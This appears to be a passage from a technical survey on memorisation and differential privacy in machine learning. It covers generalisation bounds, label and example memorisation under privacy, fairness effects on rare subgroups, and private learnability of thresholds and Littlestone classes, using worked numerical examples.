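Combined with the bounds of Attias and colleagues, this shows that for every accurate learner on the linear problem, at the smallest sufficient sample size, there is a distribution on which an efficient attacker can recover a constant fraction of the training examples exactly. The attacker designs this distribution for the learner and must either know its exact mean or have fresh samples from it. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee against reconstruction, but it does not show how much an attacker could recover from ordinary data.

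### A compressed model that cannot be traced

Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, reached the apparently opposite conclusion that good generalisation on these problems does not require memorisation. They started from a problem that Attias and colleagues had exposed in a standard theorem, which bounds the generalisation gap by a multiple of √(CMI/n). When the CMI is of order n, this bound stays constant, although the true gap shrinks as 1/√n.

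The remedy is to compress the output of any learner on the problem with loss −⟨theta, z⟩. The method uses a random matrix to project the model onto a number of dimensions proportional to log n, adds noise, then maps the result back to d dimensions. On average over the random matrix, the new model has nearly the same generalisation gap as the old one. But its CMI grows more slowly than n, so an adversary who flags a constant fraction of the training examples must also flag many fresh ones. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* later sharpened this rule.

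The two results concern different learners. Sefidgaran and colleagues show only that another model without the training data has a similar gap, so the original learner may still retain its data. A small gap is also a weaker requirement than a small excess error. A learner that always outputs zero has no gap and retains no information about its data, but its excess error can be large. Sefidgaran and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for the expected loss, but there the projection may depend on the distribution, which the learner in the lower bound has no access to.

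The decisive difference is the length of the output, theta. Mapping the compressed model back multiplies its squared length by roughly the ratio of the original dimension to the reduced one, a ratio that grows without limit. The proof by Attias and colleagues needs theta to stay in the unit ball. Sefidgaran and colleagues note this difference and say the results do not contradict each other.

A simpler construction, adding noise to theta, shows why its length matters so much. Under the loss −⟨theta, z⟩, mean-zero noise of any size leaves the expected loss and the expected gap unchanged. In the genetic study, noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate would hide the difference of 0.01 between members and outsiders. But theta would then have a length of about 100, and its loss on any one record would be almost pure noise. Rescaling theta to length 1 would bring it back into the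 ball, but would also make its inner product with the mean about 100 times smaller.

Attias and colleagues cover learners with unrestricted outputs, using a loss that penalises distance from the unit ball. The noisy theta has an excess error of about 100 under that loss and about 5,000 under the strongly convex loss. The compressed model therefore shows that a small generalisation gap does not require memorisation, but it does not provide an untraceable learner with low excess error on the problems the lower bounds cover.

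### Fitting noise in linear regression

Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi (2022), in *Memorize to Generalize*, studied a form of memorisation that involves no adversary. In their linear regression problem, each label is a weighted sum of d features plus random noise of variance σ². Even predictions made with the true weights would have an average squared training error of σ². A model with a much lower training error must have fitted the noise in its training sample.

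They assume more features than examples, features of equal variance, and true weights that are random with mean zero. As n and d grow in proportion, the training error of the best predictor approaches

σ⁴ / (σ² + 1 − n/d)

when σ² is small. With twice as many features as examples, a signal of variance 1 and noise of variance 0.01, this is about 0.0002, a fiftieth of the noise variance. An observer who knew the true weights and the features could therefore recover the noise in each training label almost exactly. If the noise is Gaussian, the model must hold at least ½ log₂ 50, or 2.8 bits, about the noise in each label, and all of this is excess data memorisation.

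The best predictor here is ridge regression, which penalises large weights and does not fit the labels perfectly. The theorem covers every estimator if the weights and noise are Gaussian, and otherwise covers only estimators that are linear in the labels.

In this example, not fitting the noise increases prediction error only slightly. The best predictor's squared error on new examples, excluding their noise, is about 0.51, mostly because n examples cannot determine 2n weights. According to the formulas of Cheng and colleagues, an estimator whose training error is at the noise level of 0.01 must add at least 0.0017 to this error, while fitting every label exactly adds 0.0004. As training error rises further, the minimum increase grows roughly in proportion, reaching 0.017 at a training error of 0.1.

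## Why can a differentially private model not match one that memorises?

A classifier that learns the word "shoebill" from a single photograph depends entirely on that photograph, and differential privacy forbids this. When a task requires memorising labels, the definition of differential privacy implies a minimum loss of accuracy. With ten labels, this loss is large at epsilon = 1 and almost zero by epsilon = 8. If the task requires memorising whole examples, a bit-counting argument rules out near-optimal accuracy even at much larger values of epsilon.

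### Labels

Suppose that someone who has seen the rest of the sample can guess the label of one training photograph with probability at most p. In Theorem 4.8, Feldman limits how often a private classifier can get that label right. Keep the rest of the sample fixed. Let A(y) be the classifier that results if the photograph's recorded label is y, and let A(0) be the one that results if the recorded label is always "heron", whatever the truth. The two samples differ in one record, so for every y

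Pr[A(y) predicts y] ≤ e^epsilon × Pr[A(0) predicts y] + delta.

Now average both sides over the labels the photograph might have had. A(0) contains no information about y beyond what the rest of the sample gives away, so its prediction equals y with probability at most p. Therefore

Pr[private classifier predicts the recorded label] ≤ e^epsilon × p + delta.

Feldman's proof assumes only a weak form of privacy, which protects the labels but not the photographs and applies to one prediction at a time. The limit would therefore hold even if the photographs were public and the developer kept the model secret and answered only one query. It also holds for predictions on new photographs of shoebills, so the proof does not need the coupling between training and test photographs that Feldman's long-tail theorem requires.

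Suppose a training set has n = 1,000 examples drawn from N = 1,000 equally frequent subpopulations, each assigned one of ten labels at random, with epsilon = 1 and delta = 0. About 37 per cent of test points come from subpopulations with exactly one training example. The best non-private learner memorises those examples' labels and gets all of these points right. The other training examples give no information about these labels, so p = 0.1 and a private learner gets at most 2.718 × 0.1, or 27 per cent, of the points right. Its overall accuracy is therefore lower than the non-private learner's by at least 0.37 × 0.73, or about 27 percentage points. If annotators had replaced a fifth of the labels with random ones, the gap would still be at least 21 points.

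The true loss is larger, because the probabilities of the ten labels must add up to 1. Suppose there are m equally likely labels and the private classifier predicts the right one with probability g. Each wrong label would have been the right one in a neighbouring sample, so it must have a probability of at least g/e^epsilon. Hence g + (m − 1) × g/e^epsilon ≤ 1, which gives

g ≤ e^epsilon / (e^epsilon + m − 1).

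This is 23 per cent in the example, and randomised response over the ten labels achieves it exactly.

A private model also loses accuracy on subpopulations with several training examples. Feldman notes that group privacy extends the theorem to subpopulations with l examples by replacing epsilon with l × epsilon. At epsilon = 1, the sharper limit is then 45 per cent for two examples and 69 per cent for three. Over all test points, the best learner is right 67 per cent of the time and a private one at most 26 per cent, a loss of at least 40 points. The private learner's true limit may be lower still, because Che and colleagues calculated exact limits for duplicated records and found them lower than group privacy suggests. By their formula, the memorisation score of a record that appears twice is at most 0.63 at epsilon = 1, whereas doubling epsilon would give 0.76.

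These losses are measured against the best non-private learner with the same 1,000 examples, which gets a third of test points wrong. They do not rule out a private learner reaching 67 per cent accuracy with more data. With 10,000 examples from the same 1,000 subpopulations, the same calculation guarantees a loss of only about 1 point.

### Larger epsilons and larger vocabularies

Theorem 4.8 gives no useful bound once e^epsilon × p reaches 1. With ten equally likely labels, that happens at epsilon = ln 10, or about 2.3. The table continues the example with 1,000 subpopulations. The first loss column applies the theorem to singletons only, and the second applies the sharper limit to all test points.

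| Epsilon | Singletons right, Theorem 4.8 | Singletons right, sharper limit | Minimum loss, Theorem 4.8 | Minimum loss, sharper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 23% | 27 points | 40 points |
| 2 | 74% | 45% | 10 points | 23 points |
| 2.3 | 100% | 53% | none | 19 points |
| 4 | 100% | 86% | none | 5 points |
| 8 | 100% | 99.7% | none | 0.1 points |

The conflict therefore weakens gradually as epsilon grows and does not end at epsilon = 2.3. But if a ten-class model with epsilon = 8 loses several points of accuracy, the need to memorise labels does not explain the loss, and a better private algorithm might recover much of it.

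The threshold rises with the number of equally likely labels. Theorem 4.8 applies up to epsilon = 6.9 with 1,000 such classes, and up to 10.8 with a vocabulary of 50,000 such tokens. But tokens in real text are far from equally likely. If a model can guess the next word with probability 0.3 from the context and the other training data, the threshold falls to 1.2, however large the vocabulary. The theorem therefore restricts language models mainly on unpredictable text, such as names, dates and account numbers.

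Long strings of this kind remain out of reach of a private model even at large epsilon. Che and colleagues derived a rule for an attacker who tries to extract a secret from a trained model and may submit a list of guesses. When delta is zero, the attacker's chance of success stays below a chosen risk level, of at most one half, if

min-entropy of the secret ≥ 1.44 × epsilon + log₂(number of guesses / risk level).

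The min-entropy measures, in bits, how unlikely the secret's most probable value is. A random four-digit PIN has 13.3 bits and a random nine-digit number has 29.9. For epsilon = 8, one guess and a risk of 1 per cent, the rule requires at least 18.2 bits, so only the nine-digit number qualifies. For the PIN, the guarantee alone would allow an attacker to succeed 30 per cent of the time.

The same limit applies when the developer wants the model to recall a string. If a nine-digit telephone number appears in only one training record, a model with epsilon = 8 can reproduce it with a probability of at most 3 in a million. The limit rises to 0.9 per cent with two records, and with three records, group privacy no longer rules out perfect recall. A private model can learn arbitrary facts that several records repeat, but not those that appear in only one.

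### Whole examples

On the tasks in which accurate models must store whole examples, a second argument compares two totals. The lower bound of Brown and colleagues requires a near-optimal model to hold on the order of n × d bits about its sample beyond what the distribution P explains. Their Proposition C.1 gives the most that a private model can hold:

I(M; S | P) ≤ n × [2.89 × epsilon × (e^(2 epsilon) − 1)/(e^(2 epsilon) + 1) + delta × d + h(delta)] bits,

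where h is the binary entropy. At epsilon = 1 and negligible delta, this is 2.2 bits per example, whether an example has a hundred bits or a million.

The proof first replaces any (epsilon, delta)-private algorithm that takes one example with a (2 × epsilon, 0)-private one whose output has nearly the same distribution. The replacement's output distributions on any two inputs are so similar that the output reveals only a few bits about its input. The terms with delta cover the small probability that the two algorithms behave differently, in which case the original might reveal all d bits. For n examples, the proof fixes all but one and treats the algorithm as a function of the remaining example. Since the examples are independent once P is known, the information about the whole sample is at most n times the limit for one example.

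The argument requires the examples to be independent. *Lower bounds in differential privacy* (2011) describes cases in which approximate differential privacy puts no useful limit on the total information, even when epsilon and delta are both tiny. If many records repeat the same content, the guarantee hides each record's contribution but not the shared content. Conditioning on P avoids this problem here, because any pattern the examples share belongs to P.

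The term delta × d is also unavoidable, because a private algorithm can publish each record with probability delta, which reveals about delta × d bits per record on average. For photographs of 10 million bits and a delta of 0.00001, that average is 100 bits per photograph. For the bound to be useful, delta must therefore be small compared with both 1/n and 1/d.

When delta is zero, *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) gives a tighter information bound for independent records. As stated in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023), the upper bound is epsilon²/2 nats per record, or 0.72 bits at epsilon = 1.

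### When the two totals stop conflicting

In next-symbol prediction with d = 1,000, n = N = 500 and a tenth of the bits flipped, a learner within 0.1 points of the best accuracy must hold at least 190 excess bits per singleton. That averages 70 bits per training example, about 32 times what a private model can hold at epsilon = 1. The limit on private models reaches 70 bits per example at an epsilon of about 24. At an epsilon of about 29, the two bounds no longer conflict even for a learner with no excess error. This second threshold grows roughly in proportion to d, so for strings of 10,000 bits it is an epsilon of about 300.

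These thresholds are far above 2.3, where Theorem 4.8 stops giving a useful bound for ten labels, but the information argument guarantees only a small loss of accuracy on this task. At epsilon = 1, a private learner must be at least 1.1 points worse than the best one. An argument like the one for labels raises this minimum to 3.2 points when delta is zero. It considers only the bit that the learner must predict at the test point, which a private learner can reveal with a probability of at most e^epsilon/(e^epsilon + 1).

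At epsilon = 8, the single-bit argument gives a minimum loss of only 0.004 points, while the information argument still gives 0.7. At this epsilon, a private model may reveal any one chosen bit of an example almost perfectly. But the learner can't predict which bit a test point will require, and an average singleton has about 500. The model can hold at most 23 bits per training example, or 63 per singleton if it holds nothing about the other examples. The information argument therefore matters most when epsilon is too large to protect a single bit but too small to let the model hold a whole record.

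A private learner must lose more accuracy on the cluster task, where the lower bound applies to every learner with an excess error of up to 0.1. For any fixed epsilon and small enough delta, a private learner's excess error must therefore be more than 0.1, or 10 percentage points, once n and d are large. Brown and colleagues add that this holds even if epsilon grows in proportion to the logarithm of n, which would already be too large for meaningful privacy.

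Both conflicts depend on how many examples each subpopulation, or cluster, has. As Feldman and colleagues showed, a model needs to memorise less about a cluster as the number of examples, n, grows, on some tasks in proportion to 1/n, while the amount of information a private model may hold about the cluster rises with each example. Ignoring constants, the two amounts are equal at about 67 examples for clusters of 10,000-bit strings at epsilon = 1.

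An accurate model on these tasks thus violates differential privacy at ordinary values of epsilon, but this does not mean that anyone can attack it successfully. The definition covers attackers who have unlimited computing power and know every other record, and it is violated if the inequality fails on just one pair of neighbouring samples. Brown and colleagues found experimentally that their attacks succeeded against two training methods, but this result does not follow from the theorem.

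### Why rarer groups lose more

The minimum loss depends on how much of the future data comes from subpopulations with only one or a few training examples. This share differs between groups of people or birds within one dataset. Feldman illustrates the effect with three groups, each with ten labels and Zipf frequencies, and a learner whose memorisation score never exceeds 1/2. The resulting losses equal those Theorem 4.8 gives for epsilon = ln 6 (about 1.8), because a private learner at that epsilon can label at most 60 per cent of singletons correctly.

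| Group | Subpopulations | Training examples | Test data from singletons' subpopulations | Best possible error | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5,000 | 50,000 | 3.7% | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| Small | 5,000 | 10,000 | 8.8% | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| Varied | 25,000 | 50,000 | 7.8% | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

The added error is 0.4 times the share of test data from singletons' subpopulations. If a dataset of 60,000 examples combines the large group with the small one, applying the same privacy guarantee to both raises the small group's error by more than twice as many percentage points as the large group's. Between two groups of the same size, one with five times as many subpopulations also has about twice as much added error, so the increase depends on variety as well as size. In relative terms, however, the large group is affected more, as its error nearly doubles, from 1.8 to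 3.3 per cent, while the small group's rises by less than a third.

An even smaller group does not always lose more accuracy. If a group has equally frequent subpopulations and an average of one example from each, 37 per cent of its test points depend on singletons. With an average of one example for every ten subpopulations, the figure falls to 9 per cent, because most subpopulations do not appear in the sample. Privacy then adds little error, but only because the best non-private learner already fails on most of the group.

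Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022), in *How unfair is private learning?*, applied Feldman's model to fairness. They divided the 160,000 training photographs of CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, by every combination of 40 attributes, such as hair colour. A few combinations were common, but many had only one photograph. Their first theorem shows that when data has a few common subpopulations and many rare ones, a private learner with epsilon below 1.11 and delta below 0.01 can have an overall error of at most 2.5 per cent while its error on the rare subpopulations is at least 50 percentage points higher.

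However, the theorem assumes a private learner that never errs on a subpopulation seen more than once, and no such learner exists. Changing both labels of a subpopulation with two examples would have to lower the probability of the old prediction from 1 to 0. Group privacy allows this only if (e^epsilon + 1) × delta is at least 1, and for the values in the theorem it is at most 0.04. Sanyal and colleagues' second theorem relaxes the assumption by allowing some errors on common subpopulations.

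The worked example with ten labels leads to a similar conclusion without this assumption. Suppose a minority makes up 3 per cent of the data and consists of equally frequent subpopulations, with an average of one training example each. At epsilon = 1 and delta = 0, a private learner is wrong on at least 74 per cent of the minority's test points, compared with 33 per cent for the best non-private learner. The private learner's overall error can still be as low as about 2.2 per cent if it makes almost no errors on the majority, for which it has plenty of examples. Sanyal and colleagues call a discrepancy of this size worse than random chance. This is true only compared with a coin toss between two labels, since guessing among ten would be wrong 90 per cent of the time.

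A group's loss also depends on the training method. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses DP-SGD on a small neural network. Each input combines a signal common to its whole class with a noise vector that differs between examples but has a structure typical of the class. The network memorises an example when its weights align with that example's noise vector. In ordinary training, this alignment grows a little at each step, and it grows fastest while the network still gives the correct label a low probability.

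DP-SGD caps the length of each example's gradient, which shrinks the steps that build up the alignment, and adds noise that disturbs the alignment that remains. Zhang and colleagues proved that a network trained this way has larger error on long-tailed inputs than on the data as a whole. They define long-tailed inputs by the strength of their noise component along the weights of a network trained without privacy, so these inputs are atypical members of their class and need not come from rare subpopulations. Their result explains how DP-SGD fails on such inputs, whereas Feldman's theorem gives a loss that no private algorithm can avoid.

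The groups that lose the most accuracy under differential privacy are often those that would benefit most from its protection. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) reports that, without differential privacy, membership inference succeeds more often against minority subgroups in every dataset examined. It attributes this to groups occupying different regions of the input space and large models devoting some of their parameters to particular groups. When few examples determine those parameters, each example has a more detectable effect on them. Differential privacy reliably weakens that effect, but doing so can severely reduce the model's accuracy on the same group.

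## Which tasks become impossible under differential privacy, and which stay easy?

In the ten-label example, a private learner eventually matches a non-private one as its sample grows. On some other tasks, no sample is large enough for this to happen. The simplest such task is learning a threshold, which means deciding whether a number reaches an unknown cut-off.

Success here means PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. The labels follow some rule from a known class, and the learner must achieve a small error with high probability, using a sample size n that works for every rule in the class and every distribution of the inputs. Unlike Feldman's learners, a PAC learner can't rely on a prior over distributions.

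### A cut-off next to a training point

Suppose a bird counts as an adult if its wing is at least as long as some unknown cut-off. A learner can use the shortest adult wing in its sample as its own cut-off. It errs only on birds whose wings fall between the true cut-off and the learner's. These birds make up more than 10 per cent of the population only if all n examples missed a region that holds 10 per cent of it, which happens with probability at most 0.9^n. With 29 examples, the error is therefore at most 10 per cent with 95 per cent probability, however finely anyone measures the wings.

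But this learner publishes one bird's exact wing length, and without that bird it would publish a different number. Adding noise does not solve the problem, because the amount of noise the task allows is not known in advance. An error of a millimetre is harmless if the wing lengths differ by centimetres, but it could misclassify many birds if nearly all the lengths lie within a hundredth of a millimetre of the cut-off. The learner would first have to estimate, privately, where the data lie and on what scale.

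*Differentially Private Release and Learning of Threshold Functions* (2015) reduces the difficulty of learning thresholds privately to the interior point problem, in which an algorithm is given n numbers and must output any number between the smallest and the largest. A private threshold learner can solve this problem if we label the lower half of the numbers "below" and the upper half "above", because any reasonably accurate cut-off must then lie between the two extremes. Without privacy, the problem is trivial, since each of the n numbers is a valid answer.

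### The price in examples

Differential privacy is called pure if delta is zero and approximate if delta is small but positive. For thresholds the difference is very large. Let the inputs be d-bit numbers, so that there are about 2^d possible cut-offs. For each cut-off c, consider a sample in which half the records equal c and half lie one step below it. A learner that outputs a cut-off has to output exactly c to label more than half of these records correctly. Suppose it succeeds with probability at least 1/2. Changing all n records turns the sample for one cut-off into the sample for any other. By group privacy, the learner must therefore give every cut-off a probability of at least e^(−n × epsilon)/2 on every one of these samples. The probabilities add up to at most 1, so

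n ≥ (d − 1) × ln 2 / epsilon.

*Privately Learning Thresholds* (2019) reports that Vitaly Feldman and David Xiao proved a bound of the same order for pure private learners that are allowed to output any rule.

The exponential mechanism comes close to this bound. It chooses each candidate rule with probability proportional to e^(−epsilon × mistakes/2), where "mistakes" is the number of training examples the rule mislabels. Changing one record alters each rule's count by at most one, which limits how much the probabilities can change. With 95 per cent probability, the chosen rule makes at most 2 × ln(20 × number of candidates)/epsilon more mistakes than the best candidate. For 64-bit numbers at epsilon = 1, that is 95 mistakes, so about 950 examples keep the training error below 10 per cent.

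Under approximate privacy, the argument about 2^d cut-offs fails because the delta terms add up over n changes until they exceed 1/2. Cohen, Lyu and colleagues (2022) proved in *Optimal Differentially Private Learning of Thresholds and Quasi-Concave Optimization* that the number of examples needed in this setting grows only as the iterated logarithm of the domain size, up to smaller factors. The iterated logarithm, written log*, is the number of times the base-2 logarithm must be taken to reach 1 or less.

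| Bits per number (d) | Size of the domain | Iterated logarithm of that size | Minimum n for a cut-off under pure privacy, epsilon = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 3 | 3 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 4 | 11 |
| 64 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 5 | 44 |
| 65,536 | a number with 19,729 digits | 5 | 45,426 |

The third column shows only how the required sample size grows, and it omits large factors. For the interior point problem, *Differentially Private Quasi-Concave Optimization* (2025) gives a sufficient sample size that also contains the square of a logarithm of 1/delta. For 64-bit numbers, with epsilon = 1, delta = 10^−6 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the formula comes to about 1,700 records even without its constant. The exponential mechanism, which scores each number by how many records lie on its less crowded side, can solve the same problem with about 190 records under pure privacy. So on domains of ordinary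 size, the method whose requirement grows more slowly may well need more data.

### No sample is large enough

The iterated logarithm grows extremely slowly, but it has no upper limit. The 2015 paper used this to show that private learners that output a cut-off cannot learn thresholds over an infinite domain. Alon, Livni and colleagues (2018), in *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension*, extended the result to learners that may output any rule. At epsilon = 0.1, with delta no larger than about 1/(n² log n), a learner whose error is at most 1/16 with probability 15/16 needs at least on the order of log* |X| examples, where |X| is the size of the domain, so no such learner exists when the domain is infinite.

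A learner that may output any rule could behave erratically, so the proof first finds numbers on which it behaves regularly. The proof considers samples of n numbers in increasing order, with the lower half labelled "below" and the upper half "above". Ramsey's theorem, which guarantees regular patterns inside any large enough structure, gives a set of k numbers on which the learner's probability of labelling a new number "above" depends almost entirely on how many training numbers are smaller than it. The guaranteed k is roughly what is left of |X| after taking its logarithm n times, which is why the iterated logarithm appears in the result.

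An accurate learner must raise this probability from at most about 1/3 on the low numbers to at least about 2/3 on the high ones. At most n training numbers lie along the way, so the probability must jump by at least 1/(4n) at one of them. If that training number is moved through the roughly k positions between its neighbours, the jump moves with it. Anyone who could run the learner on the same sample about n² times, ignoring logarithmic factors, could then locate the jump by binary search. Any two of the samples created by moving the number differ in only one record, so privacy gives every position a minimum probability of being the search result, whichever sample the learner used. These probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so k is at most exponential in about n². A larger domain would have more positions than that, so n must grow with the domain.

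### The mistake game

A guessing game can identify which other classes of rules have this problem. In each round, an adversary names an input, the learner predicts one of two labels, and the adversary declares the other label correct. The adversary may continue as long as some rule in the class agrees with every label declared so far. The Littlestone dimension, L, is the number of mistakes the adversary can force on the best possible learner. A binary tree can represent the adversary's strategy, with an input at each node and a branch for each label. L is the depth of the deepest complete tree in which every path from top to bottom matches some rule in the class.

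For thresholds, the adversary always picks the midpoint of the remaining range. Each answer halves the range, so L = d for d-bit numbers, and L is infinite on an infinite domain. Lines in the plane, where a point is positive if it lies on the line, are much easier. The learner predicts "negative" for each new point until it has made two mistakes. These reveal two points on the line, which determine it, so L = 2 even though there are infinitely many lines.

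Without privacy, the number of examples needed depends on a different quantity, the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For thresholds it is 1, because no threshold labels the smaller of two numbers "above" and the larger "below".

A theorem of the logician Saharon Shelah shows that every class with Littlestone dimension L contains a copy of the thresholds on about log₂ L points. A class with infinite L therefore contains threshold problems of every finite size, so Alon and colleagues' theorem rules out learning it privately. *Ramsey Theorems for Trees and a General 'Private Learning Implies Online Learning'* (2024) extends this conclusion to tasks with more than two labels.

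Bun, Livni and Moran (2020) proved the converse for two labels in *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction*, so a class is learnable under approximate differential privacy exactly when L is finite. The same condition determines whether a class is learnable online, where an adversary chooses the examples one at a time and privacy is not required.

The proof starts from an online learner that never makes more than L mistakes. After L mistakes, the learner must have identified the true rule, because otherwise an adversary could force another mistake. So if it usually makes L mistakes on a random sample, it usually outputs the same rule. If it usually makes only L − 1, it is run on two samples. The two resulting rules either often coincide or disagree about some input. If they disagree, a coin toss chooses a label for that input, and the labelled example is added to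 the sample whose rule gets it wrong. This forces the last mistake. Half the time the coin gives the correct label, and the learner then outputs the true rule. When the learner makes fewer mistakes, repeating this step takes up to about 2^L coin tosses, so some accurate rule appears with probability roughly 2^(−2^L).

A private learner can then run the procedure on many separate samples and count how often it outputs each rule. One record affects only one run, so the learner can use a private histogram to publish the rules that occur often, then use the exponential mechanism and fresh data to choose an accurate one. The final rule depends on what recurs across samples, so the learner does not need any single record.

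### How many examples a finite dimension requires

The original construction required a huge number of training examples. For L = 5, 2^(2^L) is already about 4.3 billion. Later work reduced the requirement to about L^6, and *Private Learning of Littlestone Classes, Revisited* (Lyu, 2025) reduced it to about L^5. *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes* (Moran and Yan, 2026) then reduced it to the order of L log L for fixed accuracy and privacy.

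Their method is easiest to follow for linear subspaces, where a vector is positive if it lies in an unknown subspace of dimension at most L. Among the subspaces spanned by its positive examples, the learner gives higher probability to those that contain more of these examples, but applies a penalty for each dimension. At epsilon = 1 and delta = 10^−6, an extra dimension has to bring in about 33 more examples to offset its penalty. A subspace that is a candidate only because of one record is therefore at most delta/8 times as probable as the smaller subspace that remains without that record, which is small enough for delta to cover. The number of examples needed for this class is proportional to L, as it is without privacy.

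Results for thresholds suggested that even less data might be enough whenever the VC dimension is small. Several researchers conjectured a general bound that depends on L only through its iterated logarithm. *Refuting the Log-Star Conjecture for Private Learning* (Stemmer and Tsfadia, 2026) disproved the conjecture with classes of VC dimension 2 that need on the order of L log L examples.

Their proof uses a hidden chain of L − 2 nested sets. Each example reveals one set, chosen at random from the chain, and the learner must name an element of the largest set. Without privacy, one example is enough, because every element of a smaller set also belongs to the largest. For a private learner, consider the level of the chain at which the named element first appears. If we erase the examples from that level, (L − 1)^4 equally likely sets could fill the gap, and the element is new in at most one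 of them, so the chance of a match is at most 1 in (L − 1)^4. With about n/L examples per level, the erased examples can multiply that chance by at most about e^(1.7n/L) under privacy at epsilon = 1. For a match to be likely, n has to be of order L log L. Stemmer and Tsfadia then convert this problem into yes-or-no classification.

Littlestone dimension determines whether private learning is possible but not how many examples it takes. At a dimension of 64, ignoring constants and smaller factors, learning thresholds takes about 5 examples and learning the hardest classes takes about 380.

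### What a threshold learner must remember

Thresholds also connect private learnability to memorisation. In Proposition B.1, Brown and colleagues consider a learner that gets a single d-bit example. The cut-off is a random string of d bits. An example consists of a prefix of random length, then a 1, then zeros. Half the time the prefix is copied from the cut-off, and the label then reveals the cut-off's next bit, which turns the task into next-symbol prediction. Otherwise the prefix is random and unrelated to the cut-off.

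The learner can't tell which kind of prefix it has, so it must store both kinds. For long strings, a learner with excess error alpha must hold at least about

(d + 1)/4 × (1 − 2h(8 alpha))

bits of excess information, where h is the binary entropy. For d = 1,000, that is about 217 bits at an excess error of 0.1 percentage points and 250 bits as the excess error approaches zero. The bound disappears at about 1.4 points.

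Earlier bounds were much smaller or covered fewer learners. *Learners that Use Little Information* (Bassily, Moran and colleagues, 2017) proved a bound for learners that must output a cut-off consistent with every training label. *A Direct Sum Result for the Information Complexity of Learning* (2018) removed that bound's dependence on sample size. *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (Livni and Moran, 2020) proved that for every accurate threshold learner, there is a distribution of examples on which the PAC-Bayes bound is arbitrarily large. PAC-Bayes bounds limit test error by how far the learner's output distribution, given the sample, diverges from a distribution fixed beforehand. With the best choice of fixed distribution, the average divergence equals the mutual information between model and sample.

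| Result | Learners covered | Minimum information, up to constants | For d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bassily and colleagues | Output a cut-off that fits all n labels | log d / n² | 10/n² bits |
| *A Direct Sum Result for the Information Complexity of Learning* | The same, with at least two examples | log d | 10 bits |
| Livni and Moran, as Brown and colleagues apply it | All sufficiently accurate learners, two examples | log log d | 3 bits |
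| Brown and colleagues | All near-optimal learners, one example | d | up to 250 bits |

Proposition B.1 is the strongest of these bounds, but it applies to learning from a single example, where even the best learner predicts poorly. It conflicts with privacy only when data is limited, because for any finite d, a private learner with enough data can get its error as close to zero as desired. The theorem of Alon and colleagues covers every sample size, but it rules out private learning altogether only when the domain is infinite. It also lets the hard distribution depend on the learner, whereas Brown and colleagues' learner knows the process that generates its task.

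A learner that knew the distribution of wing lengths could mark 20 cut-offs that divide the population equally and use the exponential mechanism to choose among them, even on an infinite domain. Unlabelled public measurements could provide the same information. Likewise, Bassily and colleagues show that when the input distribution is known, any class of VC dimension v has an accurate learner that reveals only about v log n bits.

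Without such knowledge, limited memorisation and approximate privacy are possible for the same classes. *Finite Littlestone Dimension Implies Finite Information Complexity* (2022) shows that a learner can keep the information in its model bounded on every distribution only if the Littlestone dimension L is finite, in which case about 2^L bits suffice. Pure privacy is more demanding. For rules that are positive at a single input, Bassily and colleagues describe a learner that reveals at most 2 bits, but pure private learners that output such a rule need more examples as the domain grows.

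### Where privacy costs little

Any finite class of rules can be learned privately, even under pure differential privacy, from a sample proportional to the logarithm of the number of rules. For a million candidate rules at epsilon = 1, the exponential mechanism adds at most 34 training mistakes with 95 per cent probability. That is 10 per cent of a sample of 340 but only 0.03 per cent of a sample of 100,000. The extra error rate shrinks as 1/n, where n is the sample size, which is faster than the sampling error of order 1/√n that any learner faces when no rule fits the data perfectly.

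The ten-label tasks with rare subpopulations are also finite classes, but very large ones, because there are 10^1,000 ways to give each of 1,000 subpopulations one of ten labels. By the same calculation, keeping the additional training error below 10 per cent takes about 46,000 examples. The earlier lower bounds apply because the learner had only 1,000 examples.

Infinite classes can also be easy. Linear classifiers are not privately learnable in general, because they include thresholds as a special case, but Alon and colleagues note that they become privately learnable if the data are far enough from the boundary. The learner then no longer has to locate the boundary at an unknown and possibly tiny scale.

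Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation*, found that privacy need not slow learning in two abstract language tasks. The learner has a random sample of n strings and a list of candidate languages, each of which is a set of strings. In identification, it must choose the language that best covers the source of the strings. In generation, it must produce a valid string that is not in the sample. Under approximate privacy with a fixed epsilon, and delta no smaller than some power of 1/n, the error in both tasks falls at the same rate as without privacy, given the assumptions that yield the non-private rates.

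Differential privacy adds little error to identification because the learner compares frequencies, which one record hardly changes. Suppose the learner considers the first ten languages, the best one is among them, and any language listed before it misses at least 30 percentage points more of the data. With 10,000 strings, the bound on the non-private error is about 0.00007. Pure privacy adds 10 × e^(−250 × epsilon) to this bound, which is negligible at epsilon = 1 and becomes comparable to the non-private bound only when epsilon falls to about 0.05.

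Generating valid strings from a language can depend on noticing that a particular string never occurs. Under pure differential privacy, the learner must produce nearly the same outputs whether its sample lacks that string or contains it once. For some pairs of languages, pure privacy therefore prevents error from falling exponentially, as it otherwise could, unless the learner knows in advance how far it must search for invalid strings.

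These rates hold for a fixed distribution as n grows, so every string the source can produce eventually appears many times. The earlier limits on learning facts that appear in only one training record therefore still apply.

Repetition also matters in Mehrotra (2026), *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit*, where strings arrive in an endless stream. Generation under pure privacy eventually succeeds for every countable list of languages, but some lists of k languages require on the order of k/epsilon strings, while one string is enough without privacy. Identification under pure privacy is impossible if an adversary orders the strings and two of the languages share infinitely many strings but differ in only finitely many. The adversary can show each distinguishing string just once, and pure privacy prevents the learner from relying on so few records. If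 the strings arrive at random, the distinguishing ones recur, and private identification is possible whenever non-private identification is possible against an adversary.

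## Do real neural networks need what they memorise?

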